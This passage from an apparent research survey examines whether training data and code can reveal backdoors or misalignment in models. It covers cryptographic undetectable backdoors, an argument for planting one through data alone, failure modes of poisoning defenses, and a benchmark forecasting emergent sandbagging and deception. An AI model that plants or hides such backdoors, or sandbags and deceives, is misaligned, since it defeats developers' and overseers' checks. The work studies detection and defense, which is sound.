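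This is a weak result, since no one would expect to predict the effect of a choice without seeing it. But it does mean that a developer cannot certify a data set once and then let someone else choose the seed.

### A forecaster that also sees the code and the seed

A forecaster given D, T and r has everything that determines the model. It still fails for random Fourier features because, assuming certain lattice problems are hard, no efficient test can distinguish the tampered random numbers from untampered ones.

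Either the key or enough computing power to search for the secret direction would solve this forecaster's problem. *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a group that works on the theory of AI alignment, discusses a related construction in which a defender with the attacker's secret key could easily tell the original model from the backdoored one. ARC suggests that information about how a model was trained may therefore make detection feasible even when examining the finished model would not.

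In the Fourier construction, the forecaster has the data, the code and every random number the run uses, but these are not enough to reveal the backdoor. The forecaster lacks a record of how the designer produced the random numbers, and the secret direction appears in that computation. ARC suggests studying a variant of its formal game in which the defender has access to the designer's computation. A developer will rarely have a record of it if the seed comes from an outside company, but might have one if the seed comes from an AI agent on the developer's own machines.

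### Why replay does not rescue testing

A forecaster who can replay the training run can test the model instead of predicting its behavior, because they can train it in isolation and query it as often as they like. Replay protects against a designer who alters the finished model, as the signature construction requires, because the developer can keep the replayed model, which lacks the alteration. But if the training run itself produces the backdoor, the replayed model will have it too, and the forecaster still has to find it.

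Queries alone are very unlikely to find it. For the checksum backdoor with 128 groups, the chance that at least one of 10¹² tests hits a trigger is at most

10¹² × 2⁻¹²⁸ ≈ 3 × 10⁻²⁷.

A tester who had run a trillion tests every second since the Big Bang would have had about one chance in a billion of finding an input that triggers the backdoor. The same odds hold for any list of inputs fixed in advance, however cleverly the tester chose them. In the signature version, finding a triggering input would amount to forging a signature.

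This calculation applies only to triggers this rare. If a trigger is a phrase that turns up in one prompt in a million, 10¹² random prompts will contain it about a million times. Many backdoors that researchers plant in experiments have guessable triggers like this, and testing has a fair chance of finding them.

A trillion tests without a failure show, with 95% confidence, that the model misbehaves on fewer than about three in 10¹² inputs from the tested distribution. This conclusion is also correct for the backdoored model, but it does not cover inputs from someone who holds the key.

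Replay also gives the forecaster the model's weights, which it can inspect as well as query. This adds nothing for the seed-based constructions, because the forecaster could already compute the weights from the data, the code and the seed.

### Average behavior and triggered behavior

A backdoored run must resemble an honest one in every respect that an efficient test can measure, which helps the forecaster as well as the designer. If the average rate of bad answers differed noticeably between honest and backdoored runs, under any efficient method of sampling inputs (such as drawing prompts from a log of ordinary use) and any efficient method of judging answers, the difference would reveal the backdoor. So if honest runs produce models that answer 2% of ordinary prompts badly, backdoored runs do too, up to a negligible difference. A correct forecast of average behavior for the honest run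 is therefore also correct for the backdoored one.

Goldwasser and colleagues define a weaker form of undetectability, *statistic-access undetectability*, for detectors that see only averages, such as a model's expected error on fresh data. A backdoor is undetectable in this sense if every average in some chosen set differs by at most a fixed amount between honest and backdoored models. A benchmark score is such an average, so a forecaster can still predict benchmark scores, but the predictions don't help detect such a backdoor.

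A designer might instead make the model worse on ordinary inputs. The theorems don't show that this can be hidden, and a forecaster can detect it by replaying the training run and sampling the model's answers. By a standard statistical bound, about 26,500 answers are enough to estimate the rate of bad answers to within one percentage point with 99% confidence. Suppose a developer calls a model harmful if it answers more than 5% of prompts badly and harmless if it answers fewer than 3% badly. Rejecting the model when the estimated rate is above 4% gives a completeness of at least 99% and a soundness error of at most 1%. This takes a lot of compute, because the forecaster has to train the model, but it works no matter who prepared the data.

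In the forecasting game, a forecaster can therefore predict harm on ordinary inputs, at worst by replaying the training run, but cannot predict harm that only a key holder can trigger if the run is indistinguishable from an honest one. The guarantee for ordinary inputs also holds only while the deployed model receives the kind of inputs that the forecaster sampled. If a key holder writes one prompt in a thousand, the model misbehaves on up to that fraction of prompts, but a forecast from ordinary prompts would have put the rate at practically zero.

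### When only the key is hidden

Under statistical closeness, the honest and backdoored models hardly differ. If the statistical distance between honest and backdoored training is ε, someone could link their random draws so that both produce exactly the same model with probability 1 − ε. In an example from Bogdanov and colleagues, if honest training yields a cat-versus-dog classifier with 99% accuracy, backdoored training yields one with at least 99% − ε accuracy.

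A forecaster could predict every weight of the model correctly and still not know whether the model is dangerous. Honestly trained models contain collisions too, so the danger depends on whether a person or another AI system knows a particular vector z, and the forecaster cannot tell that from the weights.

Someone who has the key can prove it, however, and Bogdanov and colleagues suggest using the backdoor as a mark of ownership. The trainer reveals z, and anyone can check it with two queries by comparing the model's outputs on z and on an all-zeros input. The outputs are nearly the same, and no efficient algorithm could have found such a vector without the key. But nobody can show from the model alone that no one holds a key, so a developer who wants that assurance has to get it from the way the seed was drawn.

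### Which impossibility claims have proofs

It is easy to read too much into these theorems. The weakest claim is that no forecaster works for every training algorithm, which is true and can be proved without cryptography or an attacker. For any deterministic forecaster F that always gives an answer, one can write a training algorithm that first runs F on its own code and the data, then produces a harmful model if F outputs "pass" and a harmless one if F outputs "reject". F is then wrong about every data set. F can't avoid this by running the training algorithm itself, because that algorithm runs F as its first step and so takes longer than F does. The argument resembles Turing's proof that no program can decide whether every other program halts. But no developer would use such a training algorithm, so the claim matters little in practice.

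A single fixed training algorithm that defeats every efficient forecaster would be more worrying. The closest results are seed-based backdoors. Goldwasser and colleagues construct them for two simple algorithms with one hidden layer, and Bogdanov and colleagues construct them for deep networks with a frozen random first layer. These proofs assume a designer who can tamper with the seed, and they don't cover the way companies train large language models, which adjusts every layer.

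The claim also can't extend to all training algorithms, because one that ignores its data and seed and always outputs the same harmless model is trivial to forecast. The theorems leave open whether there are useful training algorithms for which forecasting is both sound and complete.

In the original game, the designer controls only the data, while the developer chooses the algorithm and draws the seed. No theorem described so far shows that every forecaster fails against this designer. Goldwasser and colleagues remark that poisoning the data would probably not give an undetectable backdoor, because defenses that look for unusual directions in a model's internal activations tend to expose it. But their remark is about existing defenses, and it doesn't prove that data poisoning can or cannot produce an undetectable backdoor.

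### Dependence on cryptographic assumptions

The Fourier result assumes that at least one of two lattice problems is too hard for quantum computers to solve efficiently. The first, GapSVP, is to decide whether a lattice's shortest vector is shorter than some length or longer than a polynomial multiple of that length. The second, SIVP, is to find a full set of independent vectors that are all within a polynomial factor of the shortest possible. A solution to either problem must work for every lattice. Nobody has proved that either problem is hard, and in 2026 AI systems began finding weaknesses in cryptography that experts had missed.

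In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack on HAWK, a lattice-based signature scheme that was a candidate for a US standard. Claude Mythos Preview found the attack in about 60 hours. For the smallest version of HAWK, the attack reduced the expected number of steps needed to recover a key from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. HAWK's designers confirmed the attack and withdrew the scheme the next day, according to The Hacker News (2026).

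The attack does not affect the problems that the backdoor theorems use. HAWK relies on the Lattice Isomorphism Problem, the task of finding a rotation that turns one lattice into another, and Claude exploited a symmetry of HAWK's particular lattice. The attack still takes exponential time, and Anthropic reports that it doesn't affect lattice-based cryptography in general. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) adds that it doesn't carry over to Falcon, a related signature scheme that rests on a different problem.

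A result from November 2026 came closer. Unreleased Claude models found a quantum algorithm for some variants of Ring-LWE and Module-LWE, two problems about *structured* lattices, which have extra algebraic symmetry that designers of encryption schemes use to keep keys short. Root.cz's *Claude objavil teoretický kvantový útok na mriežkové problémy* reports that the main claims are formalized in the proof-checking language Lean. If one enlarges the lattices in a certain way, the algorithm runs in quasi-polynomial time, such as n^(log n). For n = 1,024 this is 2¹⁰⁰ steps, compared with 2³⁰ for n³ and 2¹⁰²⁴ for 2ⁿ.

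News coverage stressed that nobody could carry out the attack. According to IT-Administrator's *Anthropic rüttelt an Post-Quanten-Kryptografie* (2026), even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would be far too few to break the smallest versions of the current standards. Vinod Vaikuntanathan, who co-wrote the 2022 backdoor paper, says in NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026) that the attack is relevant only in a world with quantum computers larger than the Earth.

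That is good news for banks, but it doesn't protect the backdoor theorems. They concern what happens as the lattices grow without limit, so an algorithm that nobody could ever run might still refute their assumption. The theorems are protected because the new algorithm works only on structured lattices, while their assumption requires only that the hardest of all lattices be hard. Anthropic says, in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Says It Found A Theoretical Way To Crack Encryption* (2026), that the result lowers its long-term confidence in structured lattices, but that three companion papers raise its confidence in unstructured ones. The assumption behind the Fourier backdoor therefore looks, if anything, a little safer than before.

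People have also claimed to break the assumption itself. Yilei Chen (2024), in *Quantum Algorithms for Lattice Problems*, announced a polynomial-time quantum algorithm for GapSVP and SIVP on all lattices, which would have refuted the assumption. Within days, Chen acknowledged a bug he did not know how to fix, as *A quick post on Chen’s algorithm* records. In August 2026, Daniel Simon of Amazon Web Services posted a draft algorithm for a problem whose solution would also threaten lattice cryptography. fprox (2026), in *Is Some Lattice-Based Post-Quantum Cryptography Broken?*, links to a refutation in Lean.

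It is hard to judge how long the assumption will hold. Bogdanov and colleagues wrote in July 2026 that neural networks had not compromised any standardized cryptographic building block and that nobody expected them to. By December, OpenAI and Anthropic had announced that their unreleased models had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They have not published the methods, but they state that the weaknesses don't affect the new post-quantum standards, several of which rely on lattices. IT-Administrator also mentions slightly faster classical attacks on structured lattices that build on OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-standing conjecture about how slow certain searches must be. None of these results applies to GapSVP or SIVP on arbitrary lattices, but the refutation shows that a conjecture can be false even if people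 have failed to disprove it for decades.

If those lattice problems turned out to be easy, the Fourier backdoor would lose its proof of undetectability. The backdoor of Bogdanov and colleagues would stay just as hard to detect, but the proof that outsiders cannot find collisions would fail, so its owner might no longer be the only one able to use it. Every honest model of that type might then be open to the same attack.

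The signature backdoor would be the last to break if cryptographic assumptions failed, because it needs only one-way functions. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* mentions the possibility that we live in "Minicrypt", a hypothetical world in which one-way functions exist but public-key encryption does not. Digital signatures and black-box undetectable backdoors would still exist there. A forecaster that can only query models would therefore gain nothing if lattice cryptography were broken.

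## Whether training data alone can carry an undetectable backdoor

The white-box backdoors described above require the attacker to tamper with the seed or edit the model. In the original forecasting game, the designer controls only the data.

No published theorem shows that data alone can carry a backdoor that every efficient test will miss. Choudhary and colleagues wrote in May 2026 that no existing poisoning attack has a formal guarantee of undetectability against arbitrary efficient tests, and Kaneko wrote in October that no known poisoning attack achieves cryptographic hardness. But nobody has proved that such a backdoor is impossible, and some results on the computational power of gradient descent suggest how one might work.

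### How far the spectral argument reaches

Goldwasser and colleagues doubted that poisoned data could escape spectral defenses. These defenses work because poisoned examples usually share a feature that the network learns to detect, and learning it tends to shift the network's internal activations for those examples in a common direction.

This is a good reason to expect ordinary poisoning attacks to fail against a careful forecaster, but a weaker reason to expect every attack to fail, since spectral defenses miss the Gaussian pancakes. An attacker who controls the seed can make the secret direction look normal because they set each hidden weight directly. A data designer can only influence the weights through training, which is much less precise, and nobody knows whether it is precise enough to hide the direction.

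*Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* (Esfandiari, MacPhee et al., 2025) notes that the provable versions of these defenses assume poisoned examples produce the largest features in the trained model. Even under that assumption, finding the poison with a guarantee means solving an NP-complete problem, which no known algorithm does efficiently in general.

### Theorems about poisoned data

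Several theorems favor the defender, but each relies on an assumption that a capable data designer could violate. Esfandiari and colleagues prove that a polynomial-time statistical test can recognize effective poisoning more often than guessing, even if the attacker has unlimited computing power. Their theorem assumes that the data source was clean at some point and that the order of the clean examples carries no information. If an AI system wrote the whole data set, the forecaster has no earlier, clean version to compare it with.

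*Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (Manoj, 2021) studies attackers who add watermarked, mislabeled examples to a training set. For some natural learning problems, such an attack is impossible. Under certain assumptions, adversarial training, which trains a model on deliberately altered inputs, also reveals that a training set contains a backdoor. Intuitively, this works because no model can both fit the mislabeled examples and ignore the watermark. Manoj also shows that filtering out the watermarked examples is nearly equivalent to training a model that is accurate and immune to the backdoor. A forecaster who can't do one should therefore not expect to do the other.

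Kaneko's theorem comes closest to answering this question. It concerns the *verifier*, the rule V that decides whether an input is a trigger. The attacker draws inputs x₁, x₂, … from some distribution, labels each according to V, and trains on the result. V may influence training only through these labels. If the trained model gives the attacker's chosen output on nearly all triggers and almost no other inputs, then anyone with a labeled sample of the same size, including a defender, can run the same training and use the resulting model to tell triggers from other inputs. The attacker therefore can't install a V that is too hard to learn from labeled examples.

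This rules out a working trigger check that nobody else can copy, but not an undetectable backdoor. In the forecasting game, D includes the attacker's sample, so the forecaster already has it and the reconstruction in Kaneko's proof amounts to a replay. The replayed model is a working copy of the trigger check and will respond if someone supplies a trigger, but the forecaster may still not know that the check exists. Kaneko states that reconstructing a verifier is different from detecting a backdoor or finding a trigger. Similarly, with digital signatures, a defender who has the complete verification key still can't sign anything.

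The theorem also covers only labels. It excludes training inputs tailored to a secret key, which a data designer who writes whole examples can produce.

### Training data as a program

Tailored inputs could matter a great deal, because training can carry out computations that the data specify. *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (Abbe and Sandon, 2020) proves this for stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard training method, which adjusts the weights after each example or small batch to reduce the error. For any learning task that some algorithm can solve in polynomial time from polynomially many examples, there is a polynomial-size network, with suitable starting weights, that SGD trains to almost the same accuracy in polynomially many steps.

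The proof builds a computer inside the network. Its processor is a logic circuit that training can't alter. The network's units output 2 whenever their input exceeds 3/2 and −2 whenever it is below −3/2. On these flat stretches, a small change in a weight doesn't affect the output, so SGD doesn't change the weight. Abbe and Sandon represent true as 2 and false as −2 and keep every unit in the circuit on a flat stretch. For example, an AND gate adds its two inputs and subtracts 2. The result is 2 if both inputs are true and −2 or −6 otherwise, so the unit outputs 2 or −2 accordingly.

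The memory consists of weights that training can change only when the circuit opens a path from them to the network's output. The sign of each weight stores one bit. While a weight's paths are blocked, it has no influence on the error, so training leaves it unchanged. If the circuit opens one and the network then gives a wrong answer, the gradient step flips the bit by multiplying the weight by −1. Abbe and Sandon chose the learning rate to make this factor exactly −1.

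The network stores an example only when its output is wrong, because a correct output produces no error. To get around this, each example includes a random bit as a guess at its label, and during the learning phase the network outputs the opposite of that guess. When the guess is right, the output is wrong and the network stores the example. This happens half the time, so the network needs about twice as many examples as the algorithm it emulates.

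Abbe and Sandon illustrate this with parity functions, which label an input by whether a secret subset of its n bits contains an odd or even number of ones. The emulated algorithm stores examples until they span all possible inputs, which takes about 2n examples, and then labels new inputs by solving linear equations.

The central lemma holds for every sequence of examples, including deliberately chosen ones. A data designer who knows the circuit can therefore decide what every training step writes by picking each label so that the network's answer is wrong, and the data set then works as a program that the training run executes.

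The network is impractical. With the activation function in the proof, it needs at least 10⁷⁹ memory units, although Abbe and Sandon note that a different function would reduce this to around 1,000. The emulation tolerates a little noise but processes one example at a time, and with large enough batches and a little noise, gradient descent cannot learn parities, whatever the starting weights. Goel, Kakade and colleagues (2022), in *Recurrent Convolutional Neural Networks Learn Succinct Learning Algorithms*, mention that later work extended the emulation to small batches. They also stress that the starting weights already contain the learning algorithm, so the network does not discover it.

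The starting weights need not be specific to one task. Abbe and Sandon describe a version that emulates a general procedure. For inputs of length n, the procedure runs all learning algorithms of at most log log n bits in parallel, tests them on fresh examples and keeps the most accurate. For it to include a program of just 20 bits, the inputs would have to be about 10³¹⁵⁶⁵³ bits long.

### Runs that are hard to predict

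*On the Computational Power of Online Gradient Descent* (Chatziafratis, Roughgarden and Wang, 2019) needs no special starting weights. It considers a soft-margin support vector machine, a linear classifier with one weight per input entry, and starts all the weights at zero. Training goes through a fixed sequence of labeled examples repeatedly, in the same order, making one update per example. The decision problem is whether the first weight ever becomes positive.

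This problem is *PSPACE-hard*, meaning it is at least as hard as every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long that takes. A generalized form of chess is one such problem.

In the proof, a weight of +1 stands for true, −1 for false and 0 for a bit not yet computed. Short blocks of training examples act as instructions. One kind of block copies a bit from one weight to another, one resets a weight to zero, and another combines two bits with a NAND gate, which is enough to build any logic circuit. Each gate takes a constant number of updates. Each pass over the data applies the circuit once to a string of n bits, then copies the result back as the next input. The first coordinate turns positive only if the circuit produces a certain target string.

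The problem is hard only if the number of passes is unlimited. A string of n bits has 2ⁿ possible values, so the target may not appear until nearly 2ⁿ passes. For n = 100, a computer that made a billion passes per second could need around 40 trillion years, which is longer than any developer trains. If the developer stops after ten passes, a forecaster can settle the question by replaying them.

The proof still matters for short runs, because a single pass can evaluate any circuit. If a forecaster could always predict the outcome with far less computation than training, it could also evaluate any circuit with far less computation than going through it gate by gate. Nobody knows how to do that. A forecaster that is right about every data set may therefore need about as much computation as the training run.

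But the finished model in this construction is an ordinary linear classifier, which is too simple to check a signature, and anyone can read from its weights how it treats each part of the input. The difficult computation takes place during training and leaves no hidden mechanism behind. Chatziafratis and colleagues extend the result to networks with one hidden layer of ReLUs, but they don't show that training such a network can plant a backdoor either. They add that the weights in their support vector machine examples get ever closer to the best fit to the data, so only the fine detail of the weights is unpredictable.

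Doron-Arad and Mossel (2026) prove in *Why ReLU?* that even a single training step can be hard to compute. They study deep networks whose units apply a polynomial such as x². In these networks, a weight goes down if its coordinate of the gradient is positive and up if it is negative. If NP contains problems that no randomized polynomial-time algorithm can solve, and the constructive univariate radical conjecture in algebra is true, then no such algorithm can determine this sign in general. Computing a specific binary digit of the gradient is harder still, at least as hard as counting all the solutions to an arbitrary logical puzzle.

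The difficulty comes from the length of the numbers. Squaring doubles the number of digits, so a chain of 100 squaring units that starts from 3 ends at a number with about 6 × 10²⁹ digits. Keeping the values small doesn't help, because a small number can also have enormously many digits. ReLUs, however, only pass a number on or replace it with zero, so the digits accumulate slowly and the exact gradient takes polynomial time to compute.

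Rounding, which real hardware does, also removes the difficulty for other activation functions. Doron-Arad and Mossel show that if every unit rounds its output to a fixed number of bits and has an efficient rule for computing slopes, a forward and backward pass takes polynomial time. If the forecaster can't compute an exact gradient, neither can the developer, who then can't carry out the training run.

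A forecaster with the same computing power as the developer can always replay a training run of polynomial length. The results on hardness of prediction therefore limit only forecasters that use less computation than training. To defeat a forecaster that replays the run, the data have to produce a model whose harmful behavior stays hidden even when the forecaster has the trained model.

### How data might carry a backdoor that survives replay

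Combining emulation with obfuscation suggests a way to plant an undetectable backdoor through training data alone. The following argument draws on published results but is not itself a published theorem.

Suppose the developer's starting network emulates an *interpreter*, an algorithm that reads a circuit's description from the training examples, stores it in memory, and then runs the circuit on every new input. Abbe and Sandon's lemma provides such a network because interpreting a circuit takes polynomial time. The examples can come in any order if each one indicates which part of the circuit it describes.

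1. An honest designer trains a harmless model, turns it into a circuit, obfuscates the circuit and writes it out as a data set D₀.
2. A dishonest designer does the same but adds a backdoor before obfuscating, which gives a data set D₁.
3. The proof for obfuscated models, described earlier, makes the two circuits computationally indistinguishable. Writing a circuit out as examples is an efficient step. If it made the difference visible, then performing that step and looking at the result would be an efficient test on the circuits, and no such test exists. So D₀ and D₁ are indistinguishable too.
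4. The developer draws the seed independently of the data, and training is efficient. By the same reasoning, the trained models are indistinguishable even to someone who has the data, the code and the seed.

The inequality s ≥ c − ε therefore applies to every efficient forecaster, including one that replays the training run and reads every weight, even though the designer changed only the data.

This argument also works for a "training algorithm" that simply outputs whatever program it finds in the data, so it doesn't depend on neural networks. Emulation extends it to gradient descent. If indistinguishability obfuscation and one-way functions exist, nobody can prove that data-only backdoors are detectable for every training algorithm, or even for every algorithm that trains by gradient descent. A proof of detectability would have to rely on something specific about the starting network or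 the data that honest designers produce.

### The starting network

The most obvious objection is that nobody trains an interpreter. The developer chooses the starting weights, so the developer would have to install the interpreter without the designer's help.

The starting weights make a large difference. An earlier paper, *Provable limitations of deep learning* (Abbe and Sandon, 2018), proved that gradient descent from random starting weights fails to learn parities in polynomially many steps if the training includes a little noise. It also reported a small experiment with a network of three hidden layers and 1,000 training images. Each image was a 13 × 13 grid of squares, and its label was the parity of the number of black squares. The network learned its training images but did no better than chance on new ones.

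Goel and colleagues partly answer this objection. They describe a network that starts from random weights and learns as well as any efficient learning algorithm that a constant-sized program can describe. The network reuses one small set of weights within and across layers, so it may have trillions of units but only a handful of distinct weights. This gives a random draw a fixed chance of producing weights that carry out a given short algorithm. The developer restarts with new random weights until one draw does well on a validation set.

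Their guarantee covers only accuracy, however, which isn't enough for a backdoor. Triggers are so rare among ordinary inputs that a classifier with the backdoor and one without it are equally accurate. Selecting by validation accuracy therefore doesn't favor the interpreter over another algorithm that learns the task equally well but ignores the designer's program. Goel and colleagues also say that the constants in their analysis are much too large for practical use.

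Fine-tuning is a less clear case because it starts from a model somewhere between a random network and an interpreter. A capable language model can already follow written instructions and work through short programs, but these theorems don't establish whether fine-tuning data could make it adopt an arbitrary program and run it reliably on later inputs.

### Learning a cryptographic check

Without an interpreter, the data have to make ordinary gradient descent build the trigger check. Examples of ordinary behavior can't do this for the signature backdoor, because the backdoored model and the original agree on every input without a valid signature. If both models label the same ordinary inputs, the two data sets are identical. The designer therefore has to include signed inputs or something else that conveys the check. If signed inputs appear with harmful answers, a forecaster that can recognize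 such answers will find them by reading the data.

Even when the training data contains triggers, the network may not learn the rule that defines them. Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each input was a list of 16 numbers between 0 and 1023, and the trigger rule depended on a secret key. In the easy version, an input was a trigger if the number at one secret position was at least 512. After training on 10,000 triggers, the attackers' models separated new triggers from other inputs with 86% to 94% accuracy, and defenders who trained on labeled samples of the same size reached 85% to 93%. In the hard version, the rule multiplied each of the 16 numbers by a secret coefficient, added up the results, and checked whether the remainder after division by 1024 was at least 512. Both sides' accuracy on new inputs was then about 50%, the level of chance. The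 attackers' models still classified 82% to 87% of their training examples correctly, so they had memorized examples without learning the rule.

This fits the theorem, but 16 numbers are too few for the hard version to be cryptographically secure. Kaneko attributes the failure to gradient-based training, which learns such rules poorly for the same reason it learns parities poorly.

The inputs in that experiment were also random, and a designer can choose better ones. This helps a lot with parity functions, where flipping a bit changes the label exactly when that bit belongs to the secret subset. A learner can therefore find the whole subset from one reference input and n variants, each with a different bit flipped, without solving any equations. It is an open question whether similarly chosen inputs could teach an ordinary network to verify signatures.

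Even if training data could teach a model the check that triggers a backdoor, the check would still have to be hidden. Gradient descent would build it out of ordinary weights, without obfuscation, and a forecaster that replayed the training run could look for it in those weights. To keep it hidden, the designer would need training data that teaches the check in a form that no efficient inspection can recognize, and no known result suggests how to write such data.

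### Opaque data

In the interpreter construction, D₁ is indistinguishable from D₀, but D₀ is an obfuscated program split into training examples, so neither looks like a set of questions and answers. A developer who expects readable data can reject both without losing completeness, as long as honest designers never submit such data.

Concealing the program in ordinary-looking text doesn't help the designer against a forecaster that knows the training algorithm. If T contains a step that extracts a program from the text, the forecaster can perform the same step and find an obfuscated program, whereas honest text would yield nothing that runs. The concealment works only if honest text contains obfuscated programs too. But gradient descent on a large language model has no separate extraction step to copy, so the forecaster would have to work out from the replayed model what the text had conveyed.

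Some legitimate training data are hard to read, such as long tables of measurements or recordings of another model's internal activations. A developer who trains on such data can't reject a data set just because nobody can make sense of it. The attack in the interpreter argument would still work only if the training algorithm executed instructions contained in its data, but the developer would have lost the simplest defense against it.

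## How data inspection and forecasting perform in practice

No theorem settles whether ordinary-looking data can hide a backdoor from a forecaster that replays the training run, and many developers would rather not pay for a replay anyway. Evidence on cheaper methods comes from experiments in which researchers plant something in a data set, then try to find it or predict its effect.

### Planted patterns and natural features

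A classic backdoor attack adds a fixed pattern, such as a small red square, to a few training images and gives those images the label the attacker wants. Many defenses treat the altered images as statistical outliers. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argued in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that no such defense can work without further assumptions, because a planted pattern may be no different in kind from features already in the data.

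They give two examples from ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. In the first, they pasted computer-generated hats onto pictures of cats. The labels stayed correct and the pictures were plausible, but adding a hat to a picture of something else made the trained model more likely to predict "cat". In the second, they did not change the data. ImageNet has a class for tennis balls, and adding a tennis ball to another picture can be enough to make a model predict "tennis ball". An attacker could use the ball as a trigger even though nobody planted it in the data.

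Khaddaj and colleagues argue that nobody can tell whether a pattern was planted without first specifying what natural data look like, though they do not prove indistinguishability in the cryptographic sense. The forecasting game avoids part of this difficulty because an exploitable weakness counts as harmful whatever its origin, so a forecaster need not distinguish planted triggers from natural ones. But if natural triggers are common, a forecaster that rejects every data set containing one will accept very little honest data.

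Khaddaj and colleagues sort existing defenses by what they assume:

- Some assume that altered and clean examples form separate groups in a network's internal activations. Attackers who know about the defense can avoid this.
- Some assume that the trigger has a particular size or shape, which a hat need not have.
- Some assume that the altered examples do not help the model on clean data. This can fail if the altered images have correct labels.
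- Some assume that the natural features a model needs each appear in more examples than the attacker can alter. This gives real guarantees, but many useful features are rare, so the guarantees cover only small attacks.

They propose a different assumption, that the trigger is the *strongest* feature in the data. Let g(k) be a model's average output on examples with some feature when exactly k of its training examples have that feature. The strength of the feature is

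s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k),

the effect of one more such example. A picture of a rare dog breed is a strong feature in this sense because each extra picture helps a lot, while grass is a weak one. An attack succeeds only if the model ignores the trigger without altered examples and obeys it with them, so g has to rise steeply somewhere. And if some other feature is stronger than the trigger, it would itself make a better trigger, so a defense would have no reason to flag the planted one first.

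To test this, they ran eight attacks on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes. For each attack, they trained 100,000 models on random subsets of the data, estimated how much each training image influenced the model's output on each of the others, and looked for a group of images that strongly supported each other. In one attack, 1.5% of the training images carried the trigger, and the model labeled only 20% of triggered test images correctly. After they removed the most suspicious tenth of the training set and retrained, the new model labeled 85% of them correctly, while accuracy on ordinary images fell by less than two points. Results for the other seven attacks were similar.

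The assumption failed once, in an attack that altered 5% of the images. A random half of that data set already contained so many altered images that one more made no difference, so the measured strength was close to zero. Using smaller subsets fixed the problem, but Khaddaj and colleagues could diagnose it because they knew which images they had altered, and a defender wouldn't. The method also needs many thousands of training runs to vet a single one, which rules it out for large models. A forecaster with enough compute for that would also have enough to replay the training run.

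### A benchmark for forecasting misalignment

Language models can learn bad behavior from data that contains no trigger. AlignmentForecastBench, a benchmark Chen and colleagues published in September 2026, tests whether a forecaster can predict this. It has over 5,000 questions, each combining one of 17 target models, one of 32 fine-tuning data sets and one of 16 failure modes.

Ten of the data sets each show one failure mode in one field, such as overconfident predictions in finance. A language model drafted the answers, a second model confirmed that each had the intended flaw, and a monitor checked that a safety reviewer would not flag it. Six more contain only verified questions and answers. The remaining 16 come from two real collections of training conversations. Some are clean, and in others 10%, 25% or 50% of the examples are faulty.

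The correct answer to a question is "yes" under the two-part rule described earlier: the rise in misaligned answers must be statistically significant (p < 0.05 in a one-sided Wilcoxon signed-rank test) and larger than the drift after benign fine-tuning. The second condition screens out trivial changes, since a rise of half a percentage point can be significant. It requires the average rise to exceed

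μ + Kσ,

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the same model's changes after six harmless fine-tuning runs. Chen and colleagues choose K for each model so that at most about 5% of other harmless runs would exceed the threshold.

The final test has 426 questions, 95 of them with the answer "yes", and uses the five most capable target models and nine data sets, all held out for this purpose. The forecaster therefore has to predict how a stronger model than any it learned from will respond to new data. The five models are still fairly weak by current standards (GPT-4.1 is one of them), and weaker than the language models doing the forecasting. A reviewer who has to approve a company's next model would usually have to rely on a forecaster weaker than the model under review.

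The main measure is AUROC, the probability that a forecaster gives a higher score to a randomly chosen "yes" case than to a randomly chosen "no" case. Random guessing gives 0.5. Frontier models that only read a sample of the data and gave a probability scored between 0.48 and 0.65. On a version of the test with equal numbers of "yes" and "no" cases, GPT-5.6 Sol was right 48.8% of the time and Fable 5 was right 51.0% of the time. Target models did no better at predicting their own changes, with an AUROC of 0.448.

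Chen and colleagues' own forecaster combines four signals in a logistic regression:

- the *base rate*, meaning how often the failure mode emerged in earlier runs with weaker models;
- a *coherence* score for how consistently the data push towards that failure mode, based on a report by an AI auditor that typically samples 100 to 200 of the 1,000 examples;
- a *spillover* score, which is the data set's highest coherence score for any of the failure modes, because data that teach one kind of misbehavior often cause others;
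- the target model's rate of misaligned answers before fine-tuning.

This forecaster reached an AUROC of 0.801 and an accuracy of 69.7% on the balanced test. That accuracy is the average of the share of harmless cases it passes and the share of harmful cases it stops. Its pass rate is therefore about 39 percentage points higher for harmless cases than for harmful ones (2 × 0.697 − 1). For Fable 5, the difference is two points.

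Part of this success has little to do with the data. The base rate alone scores 0.713, better than any frontier model that had only the prompt. But it is the same for every data set, so it cannot help decide which of two data sets is more likely to cause a behavior such as deception. When Chen and colleagues removed both scores that depend on reading the data, AUROC fell from about 0.80 to 0.74. Three of the four signals also do not depend on the target model, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the forecaster mostly estimates how hazardous a data set is in general.

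Small training runs also improve forecasts. When three frontier forecasters were shown how weaker models had changed after fine-tuning on the same data, their AUROC rose from 0.57–0.64 to 0.72–0.76. Most of the improvement came from the first example. A developer may therefore learn more by training one weaker model on the data than by asking a very capable model to read it.

### Using forecasts to filter data

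A forecaster that can find the examples responsible for unwanted behavior would let a developer repair a data set instead of rejecting it. Chen and colleagues first tried this on a mixture of good and bad examples. A language model that saw the forecaster's signals found 21% of the examples of sandbagging (deliberately poor work). Without the signals, it found 2%, or 9% after they reworded its instructions.

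Filtering 1,000 real conversations from the UltraChat collection removed 244 of them. In all four models tested, this led to less misalignment on the multiple-choice questions than no filtering. But for GPT-4.1, removing 244 conversations at random reduced misalignment even more.

The benefit of filtering is even less clear in open-ended conversation. In 1,500 automated audits of each version of GPT-4.1, an AI auditor talked to the model for up to 30 turns, and a judge scored how concerning the model's behavior was from 1 to 10. Fine-tuning raised the average score by 0.13 with the full data and 0.09 with the filtered data, a difference that could easily be chance. One possible reason is that the forecaster learned to predict multiple-choice answers, which may not indicate how a model behaves over a long conversation. UltraChat also contains little misalignment to remove, so a real benefit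 would be hard to detect.

### Predicting from a model's internal activations

A forecaster can measure how the data affect the target model instead of having a language model assess the data. *From Data to Behavior* does this by injecting a summary of the data into the target model before it is trained on them. For each layer, the summary is the model's average activation at the last word of each training example, multiplied by a scaling factor.

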